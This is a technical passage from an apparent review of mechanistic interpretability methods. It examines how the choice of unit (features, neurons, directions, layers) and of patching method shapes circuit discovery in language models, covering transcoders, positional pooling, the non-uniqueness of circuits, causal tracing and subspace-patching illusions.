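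Fitting the pairs doesn't prove that the network builds them from parts, because a long list of unrelated pairs could fit just as well. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* provides stronger evidence. Its approximation was trained on sentences in which "scientist" appeared only in roles other than subject, yet it still worked on sentences with "scientist" as the subject. If "scientist as subject" were an indivisible feature, the training sentences would have given no information about its direction. The researchers also changed the role of "clever" in a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

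In both studies, the researchers specified the roles, and all the sentences in Zhang and McCoy's study followed one template. It isn't clear how well the account extends to ordinary text, where the relevant roles may be unknown. Other concepts may not fit single directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) cites a growing number of studies that find concepts arranged on curves and surfaces in a few dimensions.

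### One label for an effect spread over several features

When the units are features, spurious localization usually means attributing an effect to one feature when several produced it. Suppose a model reads a text about Berlin and predicts the word "German". The table shows how much each dictionary feature contributes to the logit for "German", assuming a linear readout.

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
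|---|---|---|---|
| "German language" feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Berlin" feature | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "European capitals" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Follows the word *the*" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Part of the vector that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct | n/a | n/a | 1.0 |

The top feature supplied only a quarter of the logit, but an explanation might present it as the reason for the prediction because it has the expected name and the largest score. Another quarter came from the part of the vector outside the dictionary, which a ranking of features leaves out. In practice, this part accounted for about 11% of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 dictionaries.

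The label could also fail on other texts. For example, the dictionary might have separate features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", even though the word "actor" makes "film" more likely in either role. In "the actor will see the chef", the effect would be attributed to the subject feature, but it also occurs in "the chef will see the actor", where that feature is inactive.

Human concepts often don't match single features, even in the best-scoring feature dictionaries. Hu and colleagues compared their features with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings into basic components. A few features matched a component on their own, but combinations of features from several layers matched most components much better. For these concepts, a circuit diagram should label the whole group of features rather than a single one.

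## Circuits and the choice of their parts

A circuit is meant to show how features act on one another, which a list of labelled features leaves out. Researchers have to decide what counts as a component before they look for a circuit, and a different choice can give a different circuit for the same model and task.

### How to find a circuit

The search for a circuit starts from a behaviour and a set of prompts that elicit it. A standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually measure this behaviour as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

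The next step is to draw the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. Each component reads from the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier component, so the graph has an edge from nearly every component to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but about 32,500 edges.

Most methods then score the edges and prune the weak ones. ACDC, an early automated method, patches one edge at a time with its value from a prompt with other names, and removes the edge if the output barely changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces these separate runs with an estimate from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

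$$g(u \to v) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v m$$

where $z_u$ is what $u$ wrote on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is what it wrote on the altered one, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the measure with respect to the input of $v$. The method sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$.

Finally, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define *faithfulness* as

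$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every node is ablated. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3 with the circuit alone and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.75. *Completeness* is the same ratio with the circuit ablated and everything else left in place, so the best value is 0.

This check can use a different unit from the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. If the search selected one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the test keeps all 50. In the paper's experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A diagram that passes the looser test may show the right components, but the test provides little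 evidence that its arrows are correct.

### The choice of node comes before the evidence

None of these steps tests whether heads and MLPs were the right nodes. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, one setting determines whether each head or MLP gets a single score or each neuron gets its own. Another setting determines what counts as a neuron. By default, it is one coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream, but users can select the activations inside the MLP instead.

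The same model and pruning rule can produce different circuits depending on whether the search scores whole MLPs or single neurons. Suppose one neuron in an MLP raises the output by 5, another lowers it by 4, and the others do nothing. If the rule prunes any unit whose effect is smaller than 2 in magnitude, a search over whole MLPs removes this one because its net effect is 1, while a search over neurons keeps both active neurons.

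*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches over blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimisation, so it doesn't have to commit to one size of unit. It can still return only these kinds of unit, so it would miss a direction spread across many neurons. The rule for where to start looking also affects which circuits a method finds. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), which traces visual concepts through image models, starts from neurons whose activation on the image ranks in the top 1% across all samples, so a moderately active neuron can't be a starting point even if it has a large effect on the output.

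### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers moved from neurons to dictionary features partly because circuits built from neurons seemed to need far too many nodes. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, found that these circuits seemed so large mostly because of how earlier studies had measured neurons.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 to test it. They counted the same neuron at different positions as separate nodes.

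Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP as neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because only the inner neurons are natural units of computation.

The second change was to replace Integrated Gradients with RelP as the attribution method. Integrated Gradients needed ten backward passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks, whereas RelP needs one pass. RelP holds the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values from the actual run, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. It then multiplies each neuron's change in activation between the two sentences by the resulting gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness,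 matching circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. That is about 100 edges per neuron, far more than a readable diagram could show.

They also traced how the model answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they excluded 12 neurons by hand, and the search returned 257 others. They selected 23 of these whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic researchers had used learned features to find the same six groups in a different model.

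Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

The group names don't always fit the neurons. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron to words ending in "un". The names describe what these neurons seem to do on this prompt and would often be wrong for other prompts.

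The study removes one of the main arguments for learned features, at least on these tasks. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. Learned features may still be easier to understand, which the study doesn't measure. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. The study also tested only four grammar templates, and better dictionaries than the ones it used might give smaller circuits.

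### Replacement models and their error terms

Anthropic has made the most developed case for learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses *transcoders*, dictionaries that take an MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder therefore substitutes for a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a vector. In the paper's *cross-layer* transcoders, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

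Replacing every MLP with transcoder features gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an *error term* at every layer and position, which is the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly.

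The match is exact only for the prompt on which the error term was computed, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3. If the MLP outputs 4 on another prompt while the features still supply 7, reusing that error term would give 10 instead of 4.

An *attribution graph* connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The weight of the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

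$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Because everything else is fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input before its activation threshold. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour.

No arrows lead into an error term, so a strong arrow from one shows the layer and position where the transcoder missed something, but not what in the prompt caused it. The missing part can be large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a study of circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. The circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

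Error terms can also make an outdated transcoder look adequate. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a language model but kept the transcoder trained on the unedited version. A graph's *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. Its *completeness score*, which is unrelated to completeness as defined above, gives partial credit for each step that features or tokens mostly explain. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only 0.06. The paper attributes the gap to error terms absorbing what the transcoder could no longer model.

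Fixing the attention weights also hides a word's influence on where the attention heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in their graph of the computation. They suspect that it mainly affected where the heads attended.

### Matching outputs by different steps

A replacement can match a model's outputs exactly on its training data and still compute them differently. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a model that takes the absolute value of each input number separately. He trained a transcoder on data in which 5% of the examples were the same vector, with 1 for its first three numbers and 0 for the rest. The transcoder learned a feature for that vector, although the model processes it like any other input. The sparsity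 penalty favors this feature because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three.

In a simplified version with three numbers, the memorised feature adds up the inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs:

| Input | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The transcoder and the model agree perfectly on the repeated vector. But a circuit drawn from the transcoder would show the second input affecting the first and third outputs, which is spurious localization. Olah mostly fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match the model's gradients. He doubts a perfect match would be desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds small gradients that an explanation should leave out.

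Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests one on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in its second layer checks that both are true. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using a second-layer feature. Its eight active features worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. A circuit drawn from them would leave out the second step, even though the network needs its second-layer neuron to produce the answer.

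The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the combined length of the feature's output weights. If one feature has two sets of output weights, each of length 1, their combined length is 1.41. Splitting them between two features would give a total of 2.

Real models show signs of this. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence on the top prediction came from the first two layers in the cross-layer version but was spread evenly across layers in the single-layer version. However, different teams trained the two Gemma versions, so other differences in training may have contributed, and nobody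 knows the true circuit.

One reader objected that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. The objection seems right for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model calculated an answer or looked it up.

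### Pooling over positions

A head does different things at different positions, but most automated methods give it, or each of its edges, one score for the whole prompt. Suppose head X raises the logit difference by 1 at the second "John" in the earlier prompt and lowers it by 1 at "to", while head Y has a small effect at both:

| Component | Effect at the second "John" | Effect at "to" | Average |
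|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Head Y | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Ranking by the average includes Y in the circuit and excludes X. If the effects are additive, X's average of 0 equals its net effect on this prompt. But on a prompt where only one of the two effects occurs, X would matter ten times as much as Y.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how pooling an edge's scores across positions affects its ranking for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They ranked the edges once by letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel, and once by adding up absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they repeated the same ranking on other data. Pooling can also overrate an edge, since one that scores 20 at each of ten positions ranks above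 one that scores 100 at a single position. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position instead of their total changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for repeats.

Haklay and colleagues' method scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, so a circuit can include a head's use of one token's value vector without including that head at every other position. To line up positions across prompts of different lengths, they divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another might both be labelled "subject". A language model can make these divisions, and it did better when given gradient scores showing which tokens influenced the model under study.

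The resulting circuits were much smaller at the same faithfulness. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should pick a later year, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also smaller for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama. Part of the saving comes from how edges are counted, but it also reflects a flaw in the larger circuits, which ignored position and so had to include an edge at every position even if it was needed at only one.

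The spans bring back some pooling because the method sums the scores within each one. When the language model put all four digits of the starting year into one span, small circuits were less faithful and larger circuits more faithful than when it separated the first two digits from the last two.

Image models have the same problem across places in an image that language models have across positions in a text. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) added up each ResNet-50 channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and the two would have cancelled each other in a single total.

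Even for one neuron on one input, the total contribution can hide cancellation, because the neuron affects the output by many routes. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in a digit classifier that was very active on images of 3 but contributed little to the answer "3". The positive and negative totals over its 16,384 routes to that answer nearly cancelled, though each was about as large as for the digits on which the neuron had a strong net effect. The scores for routes add up exactly to the scores for neurons, channels and the whole output, so one can move between these levels without changing the total. The largest network Liu and colleagues tried had about $10^{28}$ routes, so their algorithm finds only the strongest ones.

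### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a search uses sensible nodes, respects positions and finds a faithful circuit, there may be other faithful circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, they found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed.

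They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. On average, about 536 assignments fitted each circuit perfectly, giving roughly 45,500 explanations in total. One neuron can fit several gates, depending on which activations count as "true". For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 with neither input on, 1 with one on and 2 with both on computes OR if "true" means above 0.5 and AND if it means above 1.5.

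Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms using causal abstraction, which checks whether changing the network's activations has the effects the algorithm predicts. Both passed, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

The median number of explained circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. No network had exactly one explained circuit that fit.

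In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2, a real language model with far more behaviour for an explanation to match than these tiny networks have. They searched for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each preferred the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

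This is strong evidence that the usual tests don't identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses both. Removing the first circuit left 93% of the second one's edges in place, along with most of the rest of the model, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The second circuit evidently works when everything else is switched off, but here it didn't compensate for the loss of the first. The criterion is also lenient, since a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit for this task, and none of its edges was indispensable.

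Makou and colleagues didn't penalise overlap, and their results are more reassuring. They extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for a simple copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but this is weak evidence that the models process these words differently, because edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

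To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in both structure and function. A practical lesson is to repeat the search and keep only the edges that most runs select.

### Does there have to be one right unit?

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to change a model's answer can use any circuit that lets them do it.

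This works less well for claims about what a model does not use. Suppose an auditor finds a faithful circuit for a lending model's decisions that doesn't include the applicant's postcode. If another equally faithful circuit does include it, the auditor can't conclude from the first that the model ignores the postcode. Preferring the smaller circuit wouldn't settle the matter, since a size difference of one node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

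Mueller and colleagues argue that the best unit depends on the goal. They want units to give explanations that use few parts, cover many inputs, affect little besides the behaviour in question and stay faithful to the model. People also need to understand the unit if the goal is to explain behaviour, but this matters much less if the goal is to edit the model. A single neuron that switches the answer from "Austin" to "Texas" may be ideal for editing even if its other roles are unknown. This advice is sensible, but it separates a unit's usefulness from whether the network computes with it. The "blue square" feature, for example, is easy to interpret but combines two variables.

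Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose treating the unit as a hypothesis and testing it at neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to carry a computation, one can exclude it and check whether the surrounding population still performs the computation; if a population seems to carry it, one can check whether a few neurons would be enough. They also recommend revising the unit to fit what stays the same when conditions change. In the copying task, for example, the shared core is a better candidate than the edges from any single run.

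This doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but it can rule out some units without trying every level. The "state" group in the Dallas circuit would be a good place to apply it. Changing those six neurons together left the top answer the same. One could change each neuron separately, in case their effects cancel, and then a wider set, in case other neurons serve the same function. If the answer still didn't change, there would be little reason to keep "state" as a step in the diagram.

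## Interventions wider or narrower than the unit they test

A patch can support a step in a circuit diagram only if it changes what the step describes. If it changes several layers, researchers may credit one layer with an effect that neighbouring layers produced. If it changes only one direction in a layer, it may put the network in a state that no input would produce. *Causal abstraction* provides a standard for judging such patches. It compares the network with a simpler algorithm whose variables have known meanings. The algorithm describes the network correctly if changing one of its variables affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network.

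### Making the same change in the network and the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with two pairs of inputs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, A, A, B, B gives "yes", and so does A, B, C, D. One algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results.

An *interchange intervention* runs a model on one input, the *base*, but gives one of its variables the value it has on another input, the *source*. Here is what happens in the algorithm when the result for the first pair comes from the source:

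| Run | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the first result from the source | No | No | Yes |

Neither input gives "yes" on its own, so a patch that only kept the base's answer or copied the source's would fail this trial. To run the same test on a network, researchers patch the activations they think hold the first result and check whether the answer becomes "yes". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate this accuracy from random samples, because trying every pair of inputs is often impractical.

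The matching part of the network may be a direction instead of a group of neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by training a rotation of the activations. It swaps one or a few of the rotated coordinates between runs and adjusts the rotation to make the network give the algorithm's answers. Because DAS chooses a unit for its effect on the output, a large effect is weaker evidence that the unit is the right one.

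### Five layers restored, one layer named

*Causal tracing* is an early use of patching to find where a language model recalls a fact. Researchers run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model no longer answers "Paris". They run the noisy prompt again with some of the saved activations restored and record how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

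In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method to argue that GPT models recall facts in the MLPs of their middle layers, at the subject's last token. But they restored the MLPs in a window of several adjacent layers at once. If each window's result is plotted at its middle layer, the plot can show an effect at a layer that did nothing. Suppose each window covers five layers. In one imaginary model, restoring layer 14 is enough to bring the answer back. In another, the answer returns only if layers 14 and 18 are both restored.

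| Layers restored | Plotted at | Recovery if layer 14 is enough | Recovery if 14 and 18 are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 to 17 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 to 18 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 to 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 alone | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The first model gives a plateau five layers wide, although only one layer matters. The second gives a sharp peak at layer 16, although that layer has no effect in either model.

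Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared patching windows of layers with patching single layers in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of patching a window was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of patching its layers one at a time. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak. Part of the window's effect therefore came from layers acting in combination, as in the AND gates discussed earlier, and can't be attributed to any one layer.

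Patching a window of layers is still useful. If ten layers each add a little to the recall of a fact, patching them one at a time may show almost no effect, while patching a window shows roughly which layers contribute. The windowed result is evidence for a range of layers, but poor evidence for any single layer within it.

The peak also depended on how the researchers disrupted the prompt. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise and a window of five layers. The peak largely disappeared when they instead used 145 pairs of prompts in which one real subject replaced another, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

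Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. In GPT-2 Small, for example, noise made an attention head that helps with indirect object identification appear to hurt performance. They do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

Recent papers still repeat the original conclusion. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) credits causal tracing with pinpointing specific middle-layer MLPs as the main site of factual knowledge, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that factual associations are often localized in specific middle-layer MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda's comparison casts doubt on the localization to specific MLPs, but not on the general region. It isn't clear what the same comparison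 would show in current models.

### Patching one direction wakes a dormant unit

Narrow patches can go wrong in a less obvious way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries information from the input to the output. The unit $h_1$ is *causally disconnected* because it has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ is *dormant*: its value is the same on every input, but setting it to another value would change the output.

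To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one changes how far the activations extend along $v$ to match the source and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. With a base of 1 and a source of −1, the base's component along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the source's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $-\sqrt{2}\,v = (-1, -1, 0)$.

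| What the patch takes from the source | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$, both whole | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the $h_1 + h_2$ direction | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Only the $h_1 - h_2$ direction | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching the $h_1 + h_2$ direction flips the output, as patching $h_3$ does, so by this test the direction seems to carry the input. But replacing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the other input leaves the output unchanged. The narrow patch takes the difference between the two inputs in $h_1$ and adds half of it to $h_2$, which sets $h_2$ to −1, a value no input produces.

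Swapping both units has no effect because it makes two changes that cancel, as the last row shows. Patching the $h_1 - h_2$ direction raises the output by 2, and patching the $h_1 + h_2$ direction lowers it by 2.

### The same effect in GPT-2

This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 neuron activations to the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. The neurons take their input from the residual stream, so their activations often vary with the information passing through it, even if the MLP doesn't help use that information.

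Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in this MLP's neurons that would carry the signal, and another in the residual stream just after it.

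They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the model would, on average, prefer neither name.

| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
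| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, mostly without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which can't reach the output, eliminated most of its effect, as the toy network would suggest. In a similar test on the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues treated whatever the three main name-copying heads don't read as disconnected. The direction kept nearly all of its effect when that part was removed.

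Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the MLP really contains two signals about name order that normally cancel. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They also expect such a direction in almost every MLP that lies between two components exchanging a signal, and it would be odd if all of those MLPs helped carry the signal.

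Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along certain directions made the model replace one fact's answer with another's, such as "Rome" for "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to one MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to such an intervention in layers 20 to 35. This may explain an earlier finding that these edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit at a layer therefore can't confirm the peak that causal tracing found.

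### An illusion or a discovery?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about how a network represents information across many units, and argue that interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the output reads only the direction (0, 2, 1). $h_3$ is the direction (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect, although everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal.

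But that figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching, which gives it the full effect. Rescaling does the same for the $h_1 + h_2$ direction, because its remainder also points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the $h_1 + h_2$ direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as $h_3$. So Wu and colleagues are right that this test fails in the toy network. It can't sort the two directions correctly with or without rescaling. In GPT-2, where an MLP writes to 768 dimensions instead of one, the test did separate the two learned directions.

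The toy network has another weakness as an example, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Rotating its three hidden units can turn the "illusory" direction into a unit that carries the input to the output, and the other two into a disconnected and dormant pair. Nothing in the network makes the original axes special. They reply that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, and that the boundaries between these components are meaningful because heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

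Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. They point out that a drop in a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about 50% without changing any answer. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the change in this experiment was much larger. The average logit difference was about 3.5, which means odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. The direction clearly changed the model's confidence, even though it rarely changed the answer.

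Their criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction can pass that test by making the model return the source's answer, even if it works for no other fact.

Wu and colleagues' own experiments show that a narrow search can also miss a real effect. When they used DAS on the heads of layer 8 one at a time, they found no direction in any single head that made the model behave as if the names had changed places. Using the two most important heads together gave an accuracy below 20%, and only using all the heads recovered the full effect. Someone who tested only single heads would have wrongly concluded that the layer played no part in signalling name order.

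Much of the dispute is about which claim a patch is meant to support. The learned MLP direction can change the output, and Wu and colleagues are right that this is a fact about the network. But the result of patching the whole MLP is evidence against the further claim that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to signal name order, and that claim would probably be a case of spurious localization.

### How training inflates the effect of a part

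Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied in general when a part of a network's state can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the state from the base to the source, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

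The first factor is how strongly the output responds to a change along $d$, and the second is how much the state changes along $d$. The effects for a full set of orthogonal directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

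Suppose the state has two coordinates, the source changes only the first, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output responds equally to both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Patching either the whole state or only the first coordinate changes the output by 1. Patching the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.21, and patching the direction perpendicular to that one changes it by −0.21. The halfway direction describes what the source changed less accurately than the first coordinate does, but it scores higher because patching it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the source left unchanged.

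In general, the largest effect any single direction can have is

$$\tfrac12\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

which is larger than the whole effect unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. The toy network is linear, so this calculation is exact for it. Some direction in its hidden units would move the output from 1 to about −3.2, even though the source's own output is −1. A training method that rewards larger effects would pick that direction over $h_3$.

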